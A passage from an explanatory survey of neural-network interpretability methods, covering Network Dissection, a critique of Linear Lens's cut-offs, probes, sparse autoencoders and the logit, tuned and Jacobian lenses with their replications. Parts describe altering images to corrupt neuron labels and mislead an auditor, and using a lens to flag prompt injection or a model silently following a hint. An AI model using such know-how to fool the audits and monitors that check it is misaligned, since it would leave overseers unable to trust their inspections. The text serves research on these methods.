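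*Network Dissection* rated ResNet the most interpretable network, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of its units pass an overlap score of 0.04 for any concept, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It also argues that overlap doesn't show whether a unit plays the concept's role in the network's decisions.

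### The same neuron with different images

A unit's label also depends on the images used to assign it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of one ResNet18 twice, using two parts of Broden. They labelled unit 239 a pool table detector using the ADE20k images and a horse detector using the Pascal images. Of the 123 units, 60 received very different labels, while others received near-synonyms, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

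Ramaswamy and colleagues found that units usually scored below 0.04 for the concept that the other dataset had suggested, so most units probably did not respond to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses. They suspect that the labels differ because some concepts are more common in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend using images similar to those the network was trained on. This is sensible, but the label then describes how the unit behaves on that kind of image and may not hold elsewhere.

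Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, kept the same images but altered them too slightly for people to notice. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a later method in which a trained model writes a short description of the images that excite a unit most. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 scene classifier, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changed 29% of MILAN's descriptions and 6% of Network Dissection's labels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed 42% and 18%, respectively.

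The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable because they count changes differently. For Network Dissection, any new label counts as a change, even if the old and new concepts had been nearly tied. For MILAN, a description counts as changed only if its similarity to the old one falls below a cut-off, which Srivastava and colleagues chose by judging 500 pairs of descriptions themselves.

Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. For a chosen unit, the researchers altered images to lower its average activation on pixels that showed its current concept and raise it on pixels that showed another. They altered fewer than 10% of the images and changed no pixel value by more than 4/255. This gave a new label to 96% of the units they tested in the same layer. In one case, they changed unit 191's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of the 63,296 images.

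The label "bed" is accurate for the altered images, because unit 191 does activate on the beds in them. But the label summarizes the unit's activations on one set of images and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the unit. Srivastava and colleagues worried about deliberate alterations, which could mislead an auditor who relies on images supplied by the network's developer. Random noise could affect anyone, even without an attacker, although Network Dissection was fairly robust to small amounts of it.

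### Linear Lens, step by step

Network Dissection needs a list of concepts because pixels have no useful names. *Linear Lens* (Danish, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons directly in terms of inputs that do have names, such as temperature and hour of the day in a network that forecasts electricity use. Despite its name, the method doesn't turn activations into words as some other lenses do. It is non-interventional, as Danish and colleagues say, because it uses only the trained weights and activations recorded on real data. They avoid interventions because they think these reduce users' trust in an explanation.

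The method starts from a neuron's total before the activation function, called the pre-activation. In the first layer this is a sum with one term for each input feature, plus the bias. Over $m$ recorded examples, the influence of feature $j$ on neuron $i$ is the average size of its term,

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} |x_{kj} W_{ij}|,$$

and dividing by the neuron's total influence gives each feature's share, $\pi_{ij} = \mu_{ij} / \sum_{j'} \mu_{ij'}$. The entropy of the shares,

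$$e_i = -\sum_j \pi_{ij} \ln \pi_{ij},$$

measures how evenly they are spread. It is 0 if one feature has all the influence and $\ln d$ if $d$ features have equal influence. Danish and colleagues give an example with the influences 2.1, 1.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Share | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.238 | 1 |
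| Contribution to entropy | 0.366 | 0.358 | 0.175 | 0.201 | 0.342 | 1.44 |

The largest possible entropy for five features is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. An entropy of 1.44 corresponds to about 4.2 equally influential inputs, since $e^{1.44} \approx 4.2$.

The method converts each neuron's entropy to a z-score by subtracting the layer's mean entropy and dividing by the standard deviation. It labels a neuron monosemantic if its z-score is below −1.645, meaning that the neuron depends mainly on one feature. It labels neurons above +1.645 "dead" and the rest polysemantic.

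For polysemantic neurons, the researcher also selects the features with large shares, such as those above 0.15 (features 1, 2 and 5 in the example), and fits a linear regression that predicts the pre-activation from them. Danish and colleagues take a high $R^2$, the fraction of the pre-activation's variance that the regression explains, as confirmation that the selected features drive the neuron.

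A table called the Qualitative Symbolic Matrix then shows the shares as symbols, with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Three stars stand for a very strong influence, two for a strong one, one for a moderate one, and a circle for a weak one.

Danish and colleagues apply the same method to deeper layers, using the previous layer's activations in place of the input features. A neuron that depends mainly on one monosemantic neuron is called unimodal and is assigned that neuron's feature. For example, a second-layer neuron that gets 85% of its influence from a first-layer neuron that responds to temperature is also labeled a temperature neuron. A neuron with several strong sources is called multimodal, and one with no clear source is called muted. Repeating this for each layer lets them trace features to the forecast.

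They applied the method to networks that forecast hourly electricity use in two student residences, four houses, a factory, a medical clinic, a shop and an office. The networks received 24 hours of data on energy use, temperature and the calendar, and forecast the next 24 hours. They were MLPs, transformers and LSTMs (which process a series step by step and use gates to control what they remember), with layer widths from 64 to 512 neurons. Forecast errors ranged from about 3% for the office to about 62% for one of the houses.

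### What the cut-offs decide

Danish and colleagues' main finding is that over 90% of first-layer neurons are polysemantic, which they see as a sign that deep networks mix features together and are therefore hard to interpret. Their tallies for all ten datasets add up to 9,600 neurons, of which 92.9% are polysemantic, 5.3% monosemantic and 1.8% dead.

The cut-offs alone nearly guarantee these figures. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, with 5% beyond each cut-off. In any distribution, at most $1/1.645^2$, or 37%, can lie further out, so the middle class always contains at least 63% of the neurons. Even in a layer where every neuron depended almost entirely on one feature, the method would label most of them polysemantic. The paper doesn't include an untrained network, which would be an obvious control because it has learned nothing that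 could be entangled.

A neuron's label can depend heavily on the rest of its layer. One neuron in the transformer for the office has published shares of 35%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 5%, and one in an MLP for the second house has 34%, 28%, 18%, 13% and 7%. Both have an entropy of 1.48, but the office neuron is labelled monosemantic and the other polysemantic. The example neuron with an entropy of 1.44 could get any label. In a layer with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would be monosemantic if the mean entropy were 1.55, polysemantic if 1.42 and dead if 1.30.

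Danish and colleagues say that the cut-offs are relative to the layer, not universal. They call a neuron "dead" if it has no dominant feature, whether or not it is active. Normalisation removes the overall size of the influences, so a neuron with large weights spread evenly over all features counts as dead. Because the influence formula ignores the bias, a neuron can count as monosemantic even if its bias is so negative that it never activates.

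They don't always keep to the qualification when discussing their results. They describe one neuron as inactive and a possible candidate for pruning, but its shares of 22%, 20%, 18%, 20% and 20% mean only that it depends on all five features about equally. They also describe a monosemantic neuron as ignoring everything except temperature, although temperature has only 60% of the influence.

When researchers worry about "polysemantic" neurons, they usually mean neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like the city names and dates. A neuron that combines temperature with the hour of the day may be tracking something coherent, such as when people turn on the heating. Nearly any useful neuron in these networks would have to combine inputs.

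A test with known answers also casts doubt on the cut-offs. Danish and colleagues built a small network with eight inputs and four hidden neurons, choosing the weights by hand. Two neurons depended on one input each, one depended on two inputs, and one depended weakly on all eight. After one pass of training, the shares matched the design, with 95% and 94% of the influence on the first two neurons coming from a single input. But the reported z-scores were −0.88, −0.78, 0.05 and 1.62, all between −1.645 and 1.645. The stated rule therefore classifies all four neurons as polysemantic, although the paper lists them as monosemantic, monosemantic, polysemantic and dead.

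The deeper-layer tallies have a similar problem. In one two-layer network for the first house, 6 of the 24 second-layer neurons are unimodal, 6 are muted and 12 are multimodal. The paper says the same z-score rule applies, which would put 12 neurons outside the cut-offs. At most 8 can be outside, because the squared z-scores of 24 values add up to 24 and each value outside the cut-offs contributes at least 2.7. Nine of the sixteen two-layer networks in the paper exceed this limit. Some other criterion must have been used too, perhaps a judgement about whether one source dominates.

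### The regression check and the activation function

The regression check is less independent than it looks. A first-layer pre-activation is by definition a linear sum of its inputs, so a regression on all the inputs has an $R^2$ of 1 for any neuron, trained or random. Leaving out the smallest terms usually makes little difference. In the example neuron, if the inputs vary independently and each term's variation is proportional to its influence, features 1, 2 and 5 account for

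$$\frac{2.1^2 + 1.8^2 + 1.5^2}{2.1^2 + 1.8^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2} = \frac{9.90}{10.31} \approx 96\%$$

of the variance. This is true whether or not the neuron matters to the forecast.

The check can still catch one problem. The influence formula measures the average size of a term, not how much it varies, and the energy networks received inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature that is always 0.9, with a weight of 1, has an influence of 0.9 but adds the same amount every time, like a bias. A feature with the same weight that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half has an influence of 0.5 and may account for all the variation. If features of the first kind displaced features of the second, the $R^2$ would be low. The paper reports no $R^2$ values, which would have helped show how often this happens. The paper also suggests that a low $R^2$ could point to nonlinear interactions,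 but a first-layer pre-activation doesn't contain any.

Danish and colleagues say the regression checks whether the chosen features are consistent with the neuron's behaviour on real data, and that it doesn't try to reconstruct the computation. That description is fair, but the paper also makes the stronger claim that the features "functionally drive" the neuron.

A different argument is supposed to carry the shares through the activation function. Functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid never reverse the order of two values, so, the argument goes, a feature that contributes more before the function also contributes more after it. But the activation function never receives the features' contributions separately. It receives their sum. Suppose two features contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of −2.5:

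- With both features, the total is 0.5 and the activation is 0.5.
- Without the larger one, the total is −1.5 and the activation is 0.
- Without the smaller one, the total is −0.5 and the activation is 0.

One feature has twice the influence of the other before the activation function, but removing either one lowers the activation by the same amount. Danish and colleagues analyse the pre-activation because, as they acknowledge, the activation can't be directly decomposed and ReLU may suppress some values. The shares exactly describe the average sizes of the terms before the activation function, but how they relate to the neuron's output depends on the bias and on how often the neuron is active.

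### Following a feature to the forecast

This matters more in deeper layers, because each step of the trace passes through an activation function and replaces numbers with a label. If a second-layer neuron gets 85% of its influence from a neuron labeled "temperature", and that neuron gets 60% of its own influence from temperature, both neurons have the same label. But only about 51% of the second neuron's influence comes from temperature along that path, even before accounting for the activation function.

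Influence uses absolute values, so it also discards signs. Temperature could raise the forecast by 3 units through one neuron and lower it by 3 through another. Both paths would look strong, but an explanation of the forecast has to account for their effects cancelling out.

Each published trace covers one hour of the forecast, such as the first, and is based on influences averaged over many examples. The traces may show what the network usually relies on, but they can't explain why it predicted high consumption on a particular day. Their labels are also inconsistent. In the trace for the first student residence, neuron 24 of the third layer is labeled unimodal on one path and multimodal on another.

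Some of the neuron descriptions go beyond the data. In the office transformer, temperature accounts for 28% of one neuron's influence and the hour for 22%. Danish and colleagues say this neuron allows the network to detect when heating, cooling and lighting are on, but the networks had no input about heating or lighting. The explanation is plausible, but a reader could easily invent an equally plausible one for most pairs of features.

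### What 400 people thought of the explanations

Danish and colleagues also tested whether people found the explanations understandable. The same 400 participants rated explanations of single neurons (phase 1), layers (phase 2) and deeper networks (phase 3). They used a five-point scale to respond to nine statements about mental effort, trust and ease of use, clarity, and practical usefulness.

| Rating | Median in phases 1, 2 and 3 | Mean in phases 1, 2 and 3 |
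|---|---|---|
| Effort caused by poor presentation | 2.38, 2.09, 1.94 | 3.41, 4.12, 3.96 |
| Trust and usability | 3.86, 4.13, 4.35 | 3.84, 3.10, 4.32 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.91, 4.18, 4.40 | 4.88, 4.15, 3.37 |
| Actionability | 3.63, 4.01, 4.31 | 4.61, 3.97, 4.28 |

The paper reports that trust, comprehensibility and actionability improved steadily and that the effort caused by poor presentation fell. The medians support this but the means don't, and some of the means are impossible. In phase 2, half of the ratings for poor presentation were at most 2.09 and none was above 4.21, so the mean can't be higher than 3.15, but the table gives 4.12. The most likely explanation is a series of misprints, because changing only the first digit of seven means (4.12 to 2.12, for example) brings every mean within 0.04 of its median.

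If the medians are right, participants liked all the explanations fairly well and the later ones somewhat better. The statistical validation that the paper emphasises applies to the questionnaire. Reliability scores between 0.81 and 0.92 show that people answered related questions in similar ways, and a factor analysis supported the grouping of the questions. Neither result shows that the explanations were correct or that people understood them correctly.

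The study also had no comparison group. Explanations from another method, or made-up ones in the same format, would have shown how much of the approval was due to neat tables and familiar words like "temperature". Participants didn't have to use what they had learned, and about 64% had said beforehand that they trusted AI explanations.

Ramaswamy and colleagues set a harder test in their study of concept-based explanations, asking 125 participants to predict a network's output. Participants were right 64.8% of the time with explanations that used eight concepts and 60.0% of the time with example images. Given standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, that is little or no advantage. Participants' accuracy at recognising the concepts in an image also fell from 71.7% with eight concepts to 56.8% with 32, and most wanted no more than 32. A full symbolic matrix for a layer of 512 neurons and six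 features has 3,072 entries. The matrix in *Linear Lens* has only 32 rows, taken from networks for different buildings, so participants' reactions to it may not carry over to a matrix for a whole layer.

### What is worth keeping from Linear Lens

The shares themselves are useful because they take little compute and use the network's own weights on real data. For a first layer with named inputs, they also show which features have the largest terms in each neuron. Someone auditing a loan model could use them to look for neurons that depend heavily on postcode, for instance, without first building a list of concepts.

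The entropy is also more informative without the z-score. A value of 1.44 out of a possible 1.61 means the same thing in every layer with five inputs, so a researcher could compare layers or whole networks, or compare a trained network with an untrained one to see what training had changed. Using the standard deviation of each term instead of its average size would prevent a constant input from looking important.

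The approach is much harder to use when the inputs have no names. Danish and colleagues present it as model-agnostic, but all of their real examples use a handful of features like temperature and hour. In a language model, the inputs to a neuron in a middle layer are the numbers in the residual stream. There may be thousands of them, and none needs to mean anything on its own, so a table of their shares would be accurate but nearly unreadable.

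## Probes, dictionaries and lenses applied from outside

Researchers interpret a model's residual stream by applying probes, sparse autoencoders and lenses to recorded activations. These tools stay outside the network, but part of each result comes from the tool itself, and it can be hard to tell how much.

### Probes and the control task

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts labelled with some property, such as the part of speech of each word, runs them through the network and stores the activation $h$ at one layer. The probe is an ordinary classifier fitted to these pairs while the network's weights stay frozen. The simplest kind is linear:

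$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b).$$

The researcher chooses $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible on part of the data, then measures accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means the activation contains enough information to work out the label.

The difficulty is that the probe learns too. An activation nearly always identifies the current word, so a flexible probe could memorise which words are usually nouns, even if the network had no representation of nouns at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A network can't have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. They then defined

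$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both identified real parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. The linear probe's selectivity was about 26 points. The other probe's was less than 5, which means it also got more than 90% of the random tags right. Its 97% on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective.

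A selective probe can still find something that the network does not use. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 1 for Spanish text and 0 for French, and every later weight applied to this coordinate is zero. A probe would identify the language perfectly, but the coordinate could not affect the output. This is the main objection to probes, and making them more accurate does not answer it. Joshi and colleagues drew the same distinction between decoding a refusal at some layer and showing that the layer computes it.

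### Sparse autoencoders as readers

A probe also finds only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

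Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most of them stay at zero. Without the fixed length, training could lower this second penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, without making fewer features active.

The penalty shrinks strong features and removes weak ones. Suppose an activation contains one direction with strength $a$, and the autoencoder represents it with a feature of strength $f$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8, and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0. Later designs use penalties that shrink strong features less, but any limit on the number of active features still leaves out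 part of the activation.

The reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out. It includes weak features, features too rare to be in the dictionary, and anything that isn't a sum of a few directions. The active features don't describe this part, but the network may still use it. When OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a large autoencoder in 2024, its performance fell to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

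The other difficulty is that the dictionary comes from a second trained network. Its loss measures how accurately and sparsely it reconstructs activations, but does not measure how the language model's later layers use them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. Those trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Even an autoencoder trained on the activations of a network with random weights can yield features that people can label. Someone still has to name each feature, usually from the inputs that activate it most, so the problems with labelling neurons also apply here.

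Dictionaries are still useful because they can reveal features that nobody was looking for, which researchers can then test as hypotheses. But the claim that a model represents X is stronger than the claim that an autoencoder found a direction that is active on texts about X.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Lenses avoid the naming problem by using the model's own vocabulary. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist took the activation from a middle layer and gave it directly to the last step of the model, which normally receives the final layer's activation. This is the logit lens:

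$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the stream. The method requires no fitting and works well near the output. In earlier layers it often returns meaningless fragments, probably because the model doesn't yet encode words in the form that the unembedding decodes.

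Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a translation step for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's output and the model's final prediction. This divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

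The tuned lens shows how early in the network the model's output can be predicted, which is not quite the same as showing what each layer represents. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" and a later layer computes "eight" from it. A translator trained to predict the final output does best if it maps "spider" to "eight" at the middle layer, before the model has computed "eight".

### The Jacobian lens

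Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained translator with a derivative. Their Jacobian lens uses the average rate at which the final layer's activation changes when the activation at layer $\ell$ changes slightly:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

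The average covers all positions $t$ in a text, all positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and many unrelated texts. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

To compute the lens, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each and, for every sequence, made one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. This produces one square matrix per layer, after which reading an activation takes a single matrix multiplication. In their tests, ten sequences were enough for the lens to beat the other two.

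A toy example shows why an average derivative behaves differently from a trained translator. The stream has two coordinates, one for "spider" and one for "eight". In a middle layer, the first coordinate, $s$, is 1 if the text implies a spider and 0 otherwise, and the second is always 0. The later layers keep $s$ and set the second coordinate to $\text{ReLU}(10s - 5)$. One text in 1,000 implies a spider.

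| Method | Score for "spider" | Score for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Translator fitted to the final values | 1 | 5 |
| Jacobian at the spider text only | 1 | 10 |
| Jacobian averaged over all texts | 1 | 0.01 |

The translator learns that "eight" always ends up at 5 when "spider" is 1. In the Jacobian at the spider text, the slope for "eight" is steep. In the other 999 texts the ReLU is off and its slope is 0, so the average for "eight" is almost zero and only "spider" remains. The logit lens also works here, but only because the toy encodes "spider" the same way in every layer. If the later layers had moved "spider" to a different coordinate, the averaged Jacobian would have accounted for the move but the logit lens would not.

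The matrix $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a direction in the stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a paper on whether language and vision models share this geometry, folds the linear parts of the final rescaling into the unembedding. The paper shows that these directions still make sense despite the averaging, because an average of linear effects is itself linear. Each row is then exactly the direction in which a tiny step raises that token's score fastest, on average over contexts.

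Averaging also discards information. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the average favours directions that grow most through the layers, persist across token positions and behave alike in different contexts. Effects that differ from text to text tend to cancel. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the Jacobian is largest for effects at the same token position and at a few others. It treats the rest as noise and proposes building the lens from only the pairs of positions with the largest values. The largest values may not mark the most useful effects, though. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who reviewed the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, read their comparisons as showing that versions using only same-position effects were just mildly better than the logit lens.

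### Words that appear in the middle of the network

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the earlier layers, the logit lens gave words such as "been", "not" and "a". It showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. At layer 25, the top words shifted to "legs" and "claws", which, like "spiders", are not in the prompt.

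Gurnee and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are noisy up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they often include things that the text only implies, and in the last few layers they show the next word. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. In its readings, the intermediate results reached first place in the order of the calculation, 21 around layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached first place only near the end.

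One comparison of the lenses used six kinds of prompt that require a known intermediate word, which appears in neither the prompt nor the model's answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on word associations and two-hop facts like the spider question, and larger on arithmetic, poetry, typing errors and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn.

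The fitted maps partly explain this. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector $b_\ell$. That vector is the same for every text, so in those layers the lens predicts common words with little information from the activation. The tuned lens is better at matching the model's final output, which is what it was trained to do. It came closest at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was usually the worst of the three. The tuned lens is still the better choice for finding out when the answer becomes predictable.

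### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

A readable word can still be one that the model doesn't use, so Gurnee and colleagues checked the readings by intervening. They took the directions for two words, $v_s$ and $v_t$, put them side by side in a matrix $V$, and calculated how much of each the activation contained. They then exchanged the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big),$$

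where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting amounts even when the two directions aren't at right angles. For example, let "spider" be (1, 0, 0), "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation be (2.3, 0.4, 3). The activation then contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", plus the 3 that neither direction touches. After the exchange it is (1.7, 1.6, 3). The third number hasn't changed.

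The best-known test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, the answer became 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, replacing the unstated word with a random one of the same kind. The top answer changed to match the new word in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

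Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6" directly, which fits a model that identifies the animal first and counts its legs afterwards. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" overlapped with the direction for "8", and so added some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Swaps also changed a rhyme the model had planned. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the readings from Sonnet 4.5 included "fight" before the model began the second line, which it ended with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" produced "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. In another test, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts asking for the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match.

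That last result was much less reliable over a larger set of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the readings before the swap, and number words did especially badly. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens's, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

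The swap changes activations, so it isn't an unmodified-model method, but it was needed to check the lens. A large entry in $J_\ell$ means that a word's direction affects the output on average over many texts. The 30% of swaps that failed on Sonnet 4.5 show that the direction may not have this effect in a particular prompt.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the objection to probes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages, each in a language the text never named, and set it four tasks: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched language partway through. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks.

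They then replaced the language in the activations with another, for example "Spanish" with "French". When the model had to name the language or use it to answer a question, its answers changed to match almost every time, for example from "García Márquez" to "Victor Hugo". But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. Someone who had only read the activations would have found "Spanish" in all four tasks and could easily have concluded that all four relied on it in the same way.

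A lens can also miss information that a model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them at about the right point, so it must keep some track of their length. Yet in eleven such passages the lens showed almost no numbers. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping one for another changed the answer, in one case from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines, so it was tracking length there in a form that the lens could not read.

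A test with probes supports this more precisely. For each of 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a simple probe for the unspoken word by averaging the activations from prompts that implied that word and subtracting the average over all the words. They then split the probe's direction into a part that 25 or fewer of the lens's word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance.

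| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 60% |
| The part of the probe that word directions reproduce | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the word part held at its original value | 6% |

A sixth or less of the probe accounted for nearly all of its effect on the answer. The rest of the probe seems to have affected the answer mostly by causing later layers to write the word part again, because its effect nearly vanished when the researchers prevented that. Training a probe for accuracy does not favor the part that most affects the answer.

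The lens selects directions by their average effect on words, so some advantage in changing words is built in. It is more surprising that these directions also control steps the model never puts into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that a few word directions can reproduce the J-space, and they compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought. The readings can be interpreted without this comparison, but it matters how little the J-space covers. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer, beyond what the same number of random directions would, and the lens doesn't describe the rest.

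### Reviews and replications

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their responses with it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, were enthusiastic. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) also raise a problem with using the number of active word directions to count ideas. About 25 word directions are active at a time, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. But many of them name the same thing in different ways, and the added analyses that Dehaene and Naccache cite suggest about six coherent ideas in total.

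Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, was convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared format and that the lens gives useful if crude access to it. He expects it to miss concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. One case impressed him because the lens suggested something he hadn't thought of. When the model was reading search results containing a hidden attempt to manipulate it, the lens showed "injection" and "fake".

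Nanda also offers a simpler explanation for some two-step questions. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a general "capital city" and reach Paris in one step, rather than identifying France and then looking up its capital. If so, swapping "Paris" should work as well as swapping "France". Anthropic found that swapping the intermediate step works earlier, which is evidence against this explanation for Claude.

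The evidence was weaker when Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using a Jacobian lens they built from 25 texts. Their results are in the full version of the review, which is in the collection with Dehaene and colleagues.

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap a word the model has silently chosen | weak but positive effect |
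| Hold a concept in mind while copying a sentence | moderate success |
| Prompts in other languages | replicated for readings and swaps |
| Recognising a misspelled word | replicated |
| Two-step facts | some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | failed |

Nanda says the two failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. He suspects the two-step questions were too easy, because they used pairs such as France and Paris that are related in the simple way he had described. The replication also needed new questions that Qwen could answer, so its test wasn't identical to Anthropic's. For now, though, the replication offers an alternative explanation for the result most like the spider experiment.

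They also noticed that Qwen's readings on ambiguous sentences, including puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, contained single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". Anthropic hadn't reported this. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model miss more puns, but strong pushes can impair a model in many ways, and removing the tokens' directions altogether had little effect. Nanda presents the finding as preliminary.

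Other people have made the lens easier to test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, announced that the code was public and that the website Neuronpedia had a demonstration on open models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers finished lenses for eight models. *JLence* rebuilt the method on a laptop from its description, for two Qwen and two Gemma models, and found that the Jacobians matched the effects of small numerical changes to the activations to within 1–2%. That check covers the arithmetic but doesn't establish that the lens's words mean what they appear to mean.

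A reader who commented on Nanda's review tested whether a published lens on Qwen2.5-7B could detect when the model silently followed a hint, a behaviour for which he had correct labels. The lens scored 0.746 on new cases, and a baseline that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The lens did not beat the baseline by the margin he had set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. He describes this as chance, but it is slightly above chance if guessing scores 0.5, as it usually does for detectors. These are one person's self-reported results on one small model. They are still a useful warning, since a word counter takes much less compute than a lens and doesn't encourage speculation about what the model is thinking.

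### Concepts longer than one token

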